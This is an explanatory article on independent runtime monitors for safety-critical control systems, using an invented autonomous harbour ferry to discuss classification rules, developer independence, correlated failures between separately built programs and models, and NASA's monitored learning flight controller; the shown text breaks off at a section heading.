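# Online verification agents in safety-critical control loops: interference and responsibility

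## The control loop, the monitor and the parties involved

An online verification agent is an algorithm, often a neural network, that runs beside a safety-critical control system and assesses during operation whether that system is still safe. People who decide whether a ship or a plant may keep running rely on its assessments as safety evidence, much as they would rely on an inspector's report. The term comes from shipping. *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* (Odd Ivar Haugen, 2019) used "algorithm-based verification agent" for any algorithm that produces such evidence, and an online agent produces it while the ship is operating. Haugen worked for DNV GL (now DNV), a classification society, which writes technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them.

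Automatic checking tools have existed for decades, and the early ones were simple enough for an inspector to fully understand and control. Those tools are no longer adequate for modern control software, and an inspector cannot easily trace how the newer ones reach their conclusions.

### A control loop on an invented ferry

The running example from here on is a fictional small electric passenger ferry that crosses a harbour with nobody at the helm. One company, the supplier, developed the ferry's navigation system and is responsible for it. A neural network from a different company monitors the navigation system, which is therefore the "target system".

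The navigation system works as a control loop. A controller compares sensor measurements with set points (target values) and sends commands to actuators, and the next measurements show the effect of those commands and any outside disturbance. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives roughly this definition. On the ferry, the sensors are cameras, radar and a satellite receiver, the controller is the navigation computer, and the actuators are the thrusters. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, which here is the hull in the water, pushed by wind and current.

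The simplest version of such a loop holds a heading. Let *r* be the ferry's intended heading and *y* its actual heading. The controller computes the error *e* = *r* − *y* and commands a sideways thrust *u* = *K* × *e*, where *K* is a fixed number called the gain. If *r* is 90 degrees and *y* is 87 degrees, the error is 3 degrees, and a gain of 2% of full thrust per degree gives a command of 6% of full thrust. The loop then repeats with a new measurement.

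The time between two rounds is the cycle time, which may be only a few milliseconds in some industrial loops, according to Microsoft's *IoT measure and control loops*. The ferry's navigation system runs at 10 cycles a second, so it has 100 milliseconds to read its sensors, decide and send a command. At 6 knots the ferry covers about 31 centimetres in that time, so a command that arrives ten cycles late is based on the ferry's position about three metres back. In a control loop, an otherwise correct command is a fault if it comes at the wrong moment, and a late one can do harm. If the bow has already swung back when the thrust comes, the thrust pushes it past the set point, the next late correction pushes it too far the other way, and the ferry begins to weave.

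An autonomous ferry must recognise what lies ahead of it, which is harder than holding a heading. In Haugen's example, the system has to tell a canoe from a log in every sea state and every light, because it may decide to run over a log.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to which the large societies belong, grades shipboard computer systems by the consequences of their failure. Under IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), failure of a category I system leads to no danger, failure of a category II system could eventually lead to danger, and failure of a category III system could do so immediately. Steering and propulsion control fall in category III. The document excludes navigation equipment already covered by the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, but its grading is still a usable way to define "safety-critical", and the ferry's navigation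 system would belong in category III.

### What a monitor adds

A monitor is a component that observes the target system in operation and assesses whether it is safe. A simple monitor may use a sensor to measure a temperature and sound an alarm above a limit. Other monitors must infer something that no sensor measures directly, such as the safety level of the whole system, from many readings that seem largely unrelated. Haugen suggested that a designer could use a neural network for this. Software inside the control system can also provide non-physical readings of timing, the order of events and internal states.

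On the ferry, the monitor reads the sensor data and the navigation system's internal states and commands. In each cycle it scores how dangerous the situation has become, and it reacts when the score crosses a threshold. Its authority is the set of actions it may then take. It may only record the judgement, or it may warn a human, limit the navigation system's commands, or transfer control to a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted program that brings the ferry to a stop. The example leaves the monitor's authority open because most problems with monitors depend on it.

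The monitor steers no better than the navigation system, so it is useful only when the navigation system is wrong and the monitor is right, which should be rare. But the monitor makes a judgement in every control cycle, and a ferry that runs 15 hours a day goes through 540,000 cycles daily, or close to 200 million a year.

The IACS categories do not fit a monitor well. Diagnostic systems are among the examples of category I, which classification societies normally do not verify, although they may ask for information to make sure that such a system does not influence more critical ones. A monitor that only keeps a log might count as category I. But once people rely on that log as evidence, a monitor that has silently stopped working could eventually lead to danger, which matches the description of category II. A monitor that can stop the ferry in front of an oncoming ship belongs in the same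 category as the steering.

### Who is involved

The integrator combines the navigation system, the monitor and the other equipment into one working system. Under the IACS requirements, the shipyard has this role by default until delivery, and the shipowner has it afterwards, unless either appoints someone else. The role may therefore pass to a ferry company with much less engineering expertise than the yard. A yard that fits the monitor must make it work with the other equipment, but the ferry company has that responsibility if it adds the monitor three years later.

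The operator runs the ferry from day to day. In the example, it also owns the ferry and keeps a supervisor ashore who can stop the vessel. Real projects divide these roles differently. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* of *Estelle*, an autonomous ferry in Stockholm, listed a Norwegian builder, a Swedish operator and two Norwegian owners, one of them the technology company Zeabuz. *Estelle* started with a human operator on board, and supervision from shore was the long-term aim.

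The classification society surveys the vessel and keeps it "in class" for as long as it complies with the rules, but does not run the ship or vouch for every voyage. Class rests on the understanding that competent people load, operate and maintain the ship properly, and the owner must report any defect that may affect class between surveys (IACS, 2022). The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, ranks above the society. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, but the code is voluntary for now and covers only cargo ships (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*). The invented ferry carries passengers, so its approval is still up to its flag state.

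The last party, the company that built the monitor, has no settled role. The IACS requirements define a "system supplier", who delivers software under the integrator's coordination, and a "service supplier", an outside firm whose measurements and tests surveyors use in their decisions. The company would be both, because its software is installed on board as part of the ship's equipment and the surveyor receives the software's output as evidence about another part of that equipment.

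The monitor could disturb the ferry's control because it needs data from inside the navigation system, may share a computer or a network with it, and, with enough authority, can stop the ferry on a wrong judgement. Responsibility for such a disturbance could be disputed. The navigation supplier can argue that its system worked until someone else's neural network intervened, the monitor's developer can reply that it was never in charge of the steering, and the ferry company combined the two systems. The parties also have to settle what data the systems should exchange. More data improves the monitor's judgements, but every connection is also a possible source of interference, and the supplier may regard the data as a trade secret.

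Haugen raised these questions in 2019, when DNV GL expected sensors and algorithms to take over part of the surveyor's work. Haugen wanted independent developers to write these algorithms, because a company that checks its own product tends to miss the same problems it missed during development. But Haugen conceded that uncertainty about interference might make a third party's monitor unacceptable on a ship in operation.

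### Why inspection at fixed dates fits software poorly

Surveyors have traditionally worked to a fixed schedule. Haugen gives the example of dynamic positioning, which holds a vessel in place using only its thrusters and propellers. IMO guidelines call for a survey every year, within three months either side of an anniversary date, and a full test at least every five years. Two annual surveys can therefore be 18 months apart. For the five-year survey, the ship goes into dry dock, where workers take vital equipment apart to inspect it. This is expensive and always risks damaging something.

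The scheme suits a propeller shaft, which wears slowly and visibly. Software, which does not wear, fails because of an original flaw, a later change to the software, or a change in the equipment and surroundings it was written for. An update can alter a ship's behaviour within hours, and a local surveyor with a torch and a gauge has little means of judging it. Under the IACS requirements, the society generally checks software changes at the annual survey by reviewing the procedures and change records, although some changes need its approval beforehand.

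Inspecting software on a fixed schedule has some use, but the sensible time to inspect it is when it changes, because a program that passed its tests in March is the same program in September if nobody has modified it. The IACS requirements already tend in this direction. They require an analysis of a change's effects beforehand and tests on board afterwards, and the crew must be able to go back to the previous version.

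This arrangement breaks down when the controller is an online learning neural network, which adjusts its internal weights as it operates, because every adjustment changes the software. If the ferry's navigation system did this once a minute, it would go through 900 versions in a 15-hour day and more than 300,000 in a year, and the annual survey would examine one of them. An owner can avoid the problem by freezing the network before it goes on board, but then loses the benefits of learning in service. Haugen concluded that if the learning stays, the evidence has to come from something other than a scheduled visit, and that a continuously running monitor is the obvious candidate.

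### How far ship surveys have moved

DNV GL was already trying out alternatives when Haugen wrote. In March 2019 it introduced a scheme under which some surveys no longer needed a surveyor on board, and it tested a tool on the diving support vessel *Seven Kestrel* that took data directly from the ship's control systems, as PortNews' *DNV GL, Kongsberg and Subsea 7 finish DP remote digital survey pilot* describes. Although the pandemic then kept surveyors at home, IACS (2022) counted fewer than 0.5% of annual, intermediate and renewal surveys as entirely remote in the first nine months of 2020.

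Common rules for remote surveys took effect in January 2023. They allow a remote survey only where it is equivalent to one with a surveyor on board, and complete annual, intermediate and renewal surveys still require a surveyor to be present, according to an IACS text in Maritime Cyprus' *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) facilitates Remote Ship Surveys* (2026). Most remote surveys use live video, which saves a flight, but a person still inspects the equipment on a particular day and no algorithm assesses it.

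Surveys from recorded data come closer to what Haugen had in mind. In June 2022 DNV gave the construction vessel *Deep Star* its first notation (a formal addition to a ship's class) for "data driven verification". The yearly trials of the ship's positioning system comprise about 95 tests, which used to require a surveyor or consultant on board for several days. According to DNV's *TechnipFMC in debut project for data-driven verification of DP systems*, the crew now runs the tests whenever the ship is on standby, software collects the data, and a surveyor ashore plays it back and assesses it. The crew must not be able to alter or filter what the surveyor receives. In a later trial, Lloyd's Register checked a ship's engine alarms and shutdowns from raw data during a voyage, then confirmed the results with a physical inspection, which the regulations still required. Lloyd's Register believes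 such methods can match a conventional survey, but one ship is weak evidence for that.

International rules are following slowly. In July 2026 an IMO sub-committee agreed to mark every item in its survey guidelines as eligible for remote survey, conditionally eligible or not eligible. According to ABS's *Brief* (2026), nobody may survey the same item remotely two years running, initial and renewal surveys are not eligible by default, and the planned start is January 2028.

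By 2026, data had replaced a fair amount of travel and some in-person observation, but a person still made the final decision. In *From periodic paperwork to "always on" assurance*, written for DNV that year, Harald Olav Bjørdalsbakke said that remote surveys and reviews of digital evidence had become standard tools, with the surveyor still the decision maker. Lloyd's Register, in Naftika Chronika, also expected a mixture of continuous data and physical inspection, because sensors fail and software can misread conditions. DNV's notation leaves room for software to do more, since it also covers systems that verify themselves. On *Deep Star*, the software that gathered the evidence came from Kongsberg Maritime, a maker of ship control systems, rather than from DNV.

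## Verification agents and the case for independence

Haugen used the word "agent" for algorithms that take over part of a surveyor's work. They carry out verification tasks, make some of the decisions and have some responsibility for the result. A pressure gauge, by contrast, is only a tool, because the surveyor chooses where to connect it, reads it and decides what the reading means.

Some of these agents work before a ship sails. In one of Haugen's examples, a genetic algorithm creates test cases for an autonomous vessel in a simulator. It generates a set of encounters with other craft, keeps those that bring the navigation system closest to a wrong decision, varies them and repeats the process. A designer might aim the search at the point where the collision regulations switch from requiring a vessel to hold its course to requiring it to give way. The algorithm selects the final test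 cases, but humans decide how to measure "closest" and which encounters are realistic enough to include.

If the ferry's battery temperature alarm stays quiet, the battery is below a limit that anyone can look up. But when the agent, a neural network, raises no warning, the supervisor ashore concludes that the ferry is safe, a judgement a surveyor used to make. An owner who doubts a surveyor can ask about training, employer, instruments and method. Nobody can question a neural network in this way, although a network with frozen weights has the advantage over a surveyor that an engineer can run it on the same recorded crossing many times, changing one detail at a time.

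### Who generates the evidence

Haugen took strict criteria for a "verification organisation" from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard on verifying systems and software. Such an organisation writes the test procedures, tests the system, uses its own tools and follows up the faults it finds. An organisation that only watches someone else's test or reviews the results is an assessor, because it judges evidence without generating any.

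When an algorithm does the verifying, whoever develops and controls it generates the evidence. If the classification society develops the ferry's monitor, the society generates evidence about the navigation system. If the navigation supplier develops it instead, the society becomes an assessor of the supplier's evidence, even if the surveyor's working day looks much the same. The surveyor for *Deep Star* was already close to being an assessor, since the crew ran the tests and a control-system maker's software gathered the results.

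Testing a system and observing its response gives primary evidence about it. Inspecting the supplier's development process gives circumstantial evidence, because a sound process makes a good product more likely but does not guarantee one. The monitor's judgements about the navigation system are primary evidence, but somebody also has to verify the monitor. Haugen called the results of that verification "indirect primary evidence".

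Suppose a surveyor replays 1,000 recorded encounters, 50 of them dangerous, and the monitor reacts to 48 of the 50. The result is evidence about the monitor, but it supports a claim about the ferry only if the 50 dangerous encounters resemble the ones that the navigation system will get wrong. Haugen left open how strong such evidence is.

### From bias to an outside developer

Haugen's case for an outside developer starts from the definition of verification as a process of providing objective evidence. "Objective" here means impartial, which is a weaker requirement than true. The people who gather the evidence should not favour anyone who has invested money, time or prestige in the system. Developers who check their own work do not meet this standard. Haugen argued that using an algorithm does not solve the problem, because its developers choose the training data, categories and thresholds,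 and so pass their biases into it. A monitor from the same company as the control system may therefore hide defects it should reveal.

Haugen sorted these biases using Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's scheme. Pre-existing bias comes from people and their organisation, for example from loyalty, pressure to deliver, or the habit of looking for confirmation. Technical bias comes from tools and generic algorithms the developers used for both the control system and the monitor.

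The canoe from Haugen's examples shows how a navigation system and its test generator could share a wrong assumption. The test generator needs a top speed for canoes, and a designer might use the world-record pace over 200 metres, about 11 knots. A canoe with several paddlers might go faster. If the supplier built the 11-knot limit into both the navigation system and the test generator, no test would include the faster canoe that the navigation system mishandles.

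Haugen's preferred remedy is an etic agent, which an organisation other than the supplier develops and controls. The word comes from social science, where an etic account describes a culture from outside in general terms and an emic account describes it from within, in the members' own terms. An emic agent is therefore one the supplier develops. Haugen accepted emic agents as a fallback, partly because an outsider's monitor might interfere with the control loop and blur the supplier's responsibility. The condition was that an independent party verify the agent by asking where the training data came from, who set the thresholds, how often the agent gives false positives and false negatives, and under what conditions it fails.

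Without such scrutiny, people may trust a monitor for bad reasons, such as authority or a coherent story. Haugen's examples of authority include a doctor and an expert from a classification society with 150 years of history. A supplier can offer a coherent story by presenting a tidy safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) or by pointing out that it followed a respected standard. The warning applies to etic agents too, perhaps more strongly, because a ferry operator is less likely to question a neural network that carries a classification society's name than one from the company that sold the navigation system.

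Verification requires objective evidence largely by definition. The claims about bias are empirical, and Haugen supported them mostly with general psychology and studies of commercial algorithms. The most vivid example is SABRE, an airline reservation system that favoured the flights of its owner, American Airlines. The airline's president testified that this preference was the competitive reason for creating the system. The case shows that a company may deliberately bias an algorithm in its own favour, but it is not evidence that a developer's unintentional blind spots reappear in a separate monitor.

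Haugen defined an etic agent by its viewpoint, which has to differ from the target system developer's, and treated a separate organisation as the most obvious way to achieve this. But a separate organisation may not have a different viewpoint. Researchers have measured whether separate organisations make different mistakes, though mostly on systems other than monitors.

### Independence on paper

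IEEE 1012 divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they decide for themselves what to examine and when. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. Haugen used the 2016 edition, which IEEE (2025) has replaced.

The developer of the ferry's monitor could have all three kinds of independence if the ferry company hires it directly. If the navigation supplier hires it as a subcontractor, it loses financial independence, and its managerial independence is doubtful. Technical independence is the hardest to secure, because the developer of a learned monitor needs recordings of the ferry in operation, and the supplier is the most likely source.

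Ghanem (2026) made a more basic objection in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI models that write, defend and test software. Ghanem argued that all three kinds of independence are stand-ins for a statistical property, which is that the two parties do not fail in the same places. Two companies can have separate staff, managers and budgets and still license the same AI model or train on the same public data. They would then meet the standard but miss the same things. Ghanem concluded that independence is a property of a particular pair and that somebody has to measure it.

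### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. With only two programs, a disagreement still shows that something is wrong. Swedish State Railways ran a pair of programs for signalling around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red whenever the two differed. Each program in effect monitors the other, but this check fails when both make the same mistake.

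Many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss the work with the others. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out a fault that many programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a well-tested reference program.

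Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In a million tests, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and a program from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000). They failed together 325 times, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

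Some of these joint failures came from the same geometry mistake. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees, but not both. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. An expert could therefore compare the designs of a monitor and a control system, find no shared mistake, and wrongly conclude that the two fail independently.

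Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment used student programmers, a small task and a casual development process. They believed that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had claimed only that independence did not hold for this one problem. They added that their critics had never tested for independence statistically, and that the critics' own 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

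The better answer to the critics was a replication by a group under David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of those critics, John Kelly. The group analysed 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The student programmers and small tasks are still good reasons not to apply the exact numbers to industry.

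The extra programs in the experiment did improve reliability. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one, so someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

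*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI coding agents. It gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, these 48 programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs shared an error. They computed the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them, which is sometimes different.

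This experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much using a different developer helps. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. When the same agent system had written both programs, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. When different systems had written them, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) did. Failures were not positively correlated in 12% of the same-system pairs and 32% of the mixed pairs. Using a different developer therefore helped, consistent with Haugen's argument, but more than half of the mixed pairs still had identical failures.

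### Why two error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose that, on average, the navigation system misjudges 0.2% of the obstacles it meets and the monitor misses 1.5% of such errors. If the two rates vary independently, a dangerous error gets past both systems in 0.003% of encounters, or 3 in 100,000. The invented figures below have the same averages but give a very different result.

| | Ordinary light | Low sun on wet water | Average |
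|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% | |
| Navigation system errs | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Monitor would miss the error | 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Both fail | 0.001% | 5% | 0.051% |

The true rate at which both systems fail together is 51 in 100,000, about 17 times the product of their average failure rates. Neither system was copied from the other, and within each column they fail independently. Joint failures are more frequent than the averages imply because low sun makes both systems more likely to fail.

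Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this mechanism in 1985, and Ghanem applied it to a builder and a verifier. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the control system errs in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the monitor misses the error. Then

P(both fail) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over all the situations the ferry meets and Cov, the covariance, measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Multiplying the two error rates amounts to setting the covariance to zero. If some situations are harder than others for both systems, it is positive.

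A test done in good faith can still overstate the monitor's reliability. In this example, a surveyor who plants artificial errors evenly across all encounters will find that the monitor misses 1.5% of them. It misses about a quarter of the errors that the navigation system really makes, because half of those happen in low sun. Ghanem proposed dividing the second miss rate by the first, which gives 17 here. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio below 1 would mean that the monitor misses a smaller share of errors in the conditions where the control system makes more of them.

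Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems need. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, discussed a special case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. However, the second system must be so simple that it may contain no faults at all, which makes a neural network a poor candidate.

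### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show a great deal of overlap in neural networks' errors, even though those errors do not come from a programmer misreading a specification and so might overlap less, or for different reasons.

The experiment closest to the ferry's situation tested object detectors, networks that find and label things in an image. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv8n, working alone, was wrong about 19% of the objects. Nagao and Machida then added a second camera or a second model and measured how many errors both versions made.

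| Added to YOLOv8n | Errors common to both |
|---|---|
| The same model on a camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% |
| YOLOv11n, from the same model family | 14.5% |
| RT-DETR, a different design | 9.6% |
| FCOS, another different design | 7.8% |

Their figures imply that independent errors would have coincided on at most 4% of objects in any of these pairs. If a perfect referee chose between the two answers, adding a newer model from the same family would remove only about a quarter of the original detector's errors, while adding a different design would remove about half or more. These are best cases, because a real system does not know which of two conflicting answers is right.

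Different designs do not help with every kind of error. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten kinds of model on classifying the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of them from two classes. The models confused classes with similar spectra, so the errors came at least partly from the image, and another design might well have made them too.

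Language models offer the largest samples and allow a comparison between developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with a 6.6 percentage point increase in this agreement, and having the same architecture with a 7.6 point increase. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the increase associated with having the same developer was only 2.2 points. Both results support Haugen's claim that something of the developer passes into the algorithm, but they also suggest that the developer accounts for a modest part of the agreement.

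The same study found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, and in *Ten Architectures, One Error* the errors of the four strongest models likewise overlapped more than those of the average pair. This is plausible because good models make mistakes mainly on hard cases, which are hard for other good models too. It is a problem for the ferry because the navigation system and the monitor may both improve while the monitor catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

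*Hidden Clones* (2026) analysed 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. It found that their errors varied only about as much as those of fewer than three independent voters, and that models from the same family tended to be wrong together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides less convincing evidence. It compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This may be partly because the models were trained on much of the same public internet. But the correlations exaggerate how much the models have in common, because errors in forecasting uncertain events are correlated even when no forecaster has a systematic weakness. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60% chance, both forecasts will be too low if it happens and too high if it does not.

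All these experiments compare systems that do the same job, whereas a monitor has to judge whether the ferry is in danger, which it can do without naming every object in view. Its errors may therefore overlap less with the navigation system's than a second detector's would. None of the studies compared a supplier's monitor with an outsider's on the same control system, which is the comparison Haugen's argument requires.

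### What a different developer buys

An outside developer has different incentives from the navigation supplier, even if both use the same technology. The supplier has a commercial reason to set the monitor's threshold so that its own product rarely looks dangerous, while an outsider paid by the ferry company does not. The measurements of correlated errors are not relevant to this advantage. An outsider can also write its own definition of a dangerous situation, whereas a monitor that uses the supplier's definition will miss any danger the supplier forgot to include.

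The benefit shrinks if the outsider trains its network on the supplier's data. If the people who labelled the supplier's recordings marked a low grey canoe as a log, both networks learn to classify it as a log. Many learned monitors depend on such data by design. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that learn which patterns in a model's inputs, outputs or internal values are associated with failure. It is hard for such monitors to learn to detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the data. Ghanem noted that even different vendors usually share much of their training data, since they draw on the same public sources.

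Shared sensors cause a different problem. If the ferry's camera freezes and keeps sending an old picture of an empty harbour, the navigation system and the monitor will both register the harbour as empty, however different their networks are. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when a fault corrupts or delays data before the system combines it with data from other sensors, or when the same conditions degrade several sensors at once. A separate radar feed for the monitor would protect against the frozen camera, and the supplier could install one as easily as an outsider could.

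The object-detection results suggest that the two companies' models may still share most of their errors if they are of the same type, and that changing the type can reduce shared errors more than changing the company. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found the same tendency on quite different tasks, where similar algorithms and similar inputs both led to similar errors. The largest change is to use something other than a learned model. Ghanem argued that, for the faults they cover, fixed rules and mathematical proofs do not have a learned model's blind spots. For example, a rule that stops the ferry when radar shows anything solid within 30 metres does not classify objects, so it cannot confuse a canoe with a log.

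An in-house monitor with its own radar and a simple rule could therefore catch more of the navigation system's errors than an outsider's neural network trained on the supplier's camera recordings. Haugen's preference for an outsider is sound as far as motives go, and it probably reduces shared errors somewhat, but who developed a monitor is weak evidence of whether it will notice a particular system's failures. The parties can get better evidence by running the monitor on recordings of the navigation system's past errors and comparing its miss rate there with its miss rate on errors from other sources.

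## How learned monitors detect unsafe behaviour, and how they err

The learning controllers that worried Haugen had a precedent in aviation. In the 2000s, NASA added a neural network to the controls of a modified F-15 fighter, and the network learned during flight.

### NASA's learning flight controller

The network was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. If a control surface jammed, the aircraft's response would differ from the response its conventional controller was designed for, and the network would learn a correction from the difference. It could adjust its weights 80 times a second. To keep it from reacting to every small error, the engineers flew fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures and let the network learn only from errors more than 20% larger than those they saw. They also limited how far each weight could move. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the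 NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the learning made the aircraft more stable in flight tests with simulated damage. But the weights kept changing for as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so there was no finished network to inspect.

*Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes one of NASA's monitors, the Confidence Tool. It used a neural network's weights and the history of its training data to estimate the variance of the network's output during learning. A small variance suggested that the output was reliable, and a large one could signal that learning should stop. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann ran the tool on a simulated F-15 and drew a band around the output that should contain the correct value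 95% of the time. When the pilot of a healthy aircraft gave a command, the band widened briefly and then narrowed as the network adapted. With a jammed control surface, the band became much wider, and in the worst of the three runs, close to the limit of stability, the output also oscillated widely.

Gupta and Schumann demonstrated the Confidence Tool in only three runs and gave no detection rates. The tool also has a known limitation: it cannot tell whether a learning algorithm has settled on the best solution or on one that is only better than similar solutions. A narrow band therefore means that the network has settled, possibly on a poor answer. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, describes NASA's plan to pass such information to the pilot, who would decide what to do with it.

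NASA's other monitors used fixed rules and ignored the network's internals. Bosworth explained in a presentation that they ran in the aircraft's four-fold redundant flight computers, whereas the network ran on a separate processor as a lower class of software. The engineers mainly feared that the network would suddenly command a full deflection of a control surface. Their first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set limits, such as a maximum acceleration. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues reported that when they inserted this fault, the monitor reacted at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of the roll axis, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did nothing, although the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

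The first monitor had measured the right quantity, the aircraft's response, but too late, so they added another, a "floating limiter", which checked the network's commands. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues described it in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The command could move freely inside a window that slowly followed it. If a sudden large change took the command to the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it down, and if the command stayed there, the limiter switched the network off. With the same fault, the acceleration now peaked at about 2.3 g.

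### What five current methods need to see

An outside developer may see only the inputs and outputs of the ferry's navigation system, which is called black-box access. Current monitoring methods differ a good deal in how much more access they need.

| Method | Data during operation | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Sensor data | A sample of the training data |
| Predicting failure from internal activations | Values inside the controller's network | Examples of the controller's errors, with the internal values |
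| Estimating risk with a Markov model | Sensor readings | Runs labelled with the true situation |
| Checking a safety certificate ahead of time | The ferry's state | The certificate, a model of the ferry's motion and the limits on its commands |
| Gathering evidence against a certificate | The ferry's state | The certificate |

Here, "state" means quantities such as position, heading and speed. The monitor's developer can measure some of these with its own satellite receiver and radar, without asking the supplier. Only the second method has to read the controller's internal values while the ferry is running.

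### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor can measure how unusual the current input is. For a camera, the developer chooses some image features, calculates the mean and standard deviation of each over the training images, and sets a distance beyond which an image counts as unfamiliar.

Suppose brightness in the training images averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and contrast averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. In low sun, the camera produces an image with a brightness of 190 and a contrast of 25. The brightness is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and the contrast is 2.5 below, so the image's distance from the training mean is √(3.5² + 2.5²), or 4.3. With a threshold of 3, the monitor flags the image. A real monitor would use many more features, often extracted by a neural network, and would allow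 for correlations between them.

If the two features are independent and normally distributed, 1.1% of ordinary images exceed a threshold of 3, which makes about 6,000 flags a day at 540,000 cycles a day. The developer would have to raise the threshold or wait for a run of flags, and either change makes the monitor slower or less sensitive.

The more basic weakness is that an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous. A newly painted quay is unfamiliar but harmless. A low grey canoe on grey water may be mistaken for a log even though every feature of the image looks ordinary. The distance has no fixed relation to the probability of a collision, so the method by itself provides no safety guarantee. An outsider also needs a sample of the images used to train the navigation system. If the supplier does not share one, the outsider can compare the camera's view only with the outsider's own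 recordings, which may not show what is unfamiliar to the navigation system.

### Signs of failure inside the controller

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each neuron passes on a number called its activation. Some patterns of activations may be more common when the network is about to make a mistake. To find them, a developer runs the navigation system on recordings, saves the activations and marks each output as right or wrong. The developer then trains a second, much smaller model to predict from the activations whether an output is wrong.

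In a minimal version with two neurons, the small model could compute *z* = −3 + 2*a*₁ + 4*a*₂ and convert the result to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If the activations are 0.4 and 0.8, *z* is 1 and the estimated probability of an error is 73%. (The numbers are invented, and real versions use hundreds or thousands of activations.)

This monitor is closer to what the ferry operator needs than the first one, because it predicts errors instead of unfamiliarity. It can also detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the final output, for example when the activations for "canoe" and "log" are almost equally strong. It will probably miss an error if the network's activations are the same as for a correct answer. For kinds of error that are rare in the recordings, a score of 73% can't be treated as a probability.

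An outsider using this method depends on the supplier for a live feed of internal values, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret, and for notice of every update. Retraining the navigation network can change what each neuron responds to, which makes the weights 2 and 4 in the formula meaningless. If the network learns during operation, this could happen gradually while the monitor is in use.

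### Estimating risk with a learned Markov model

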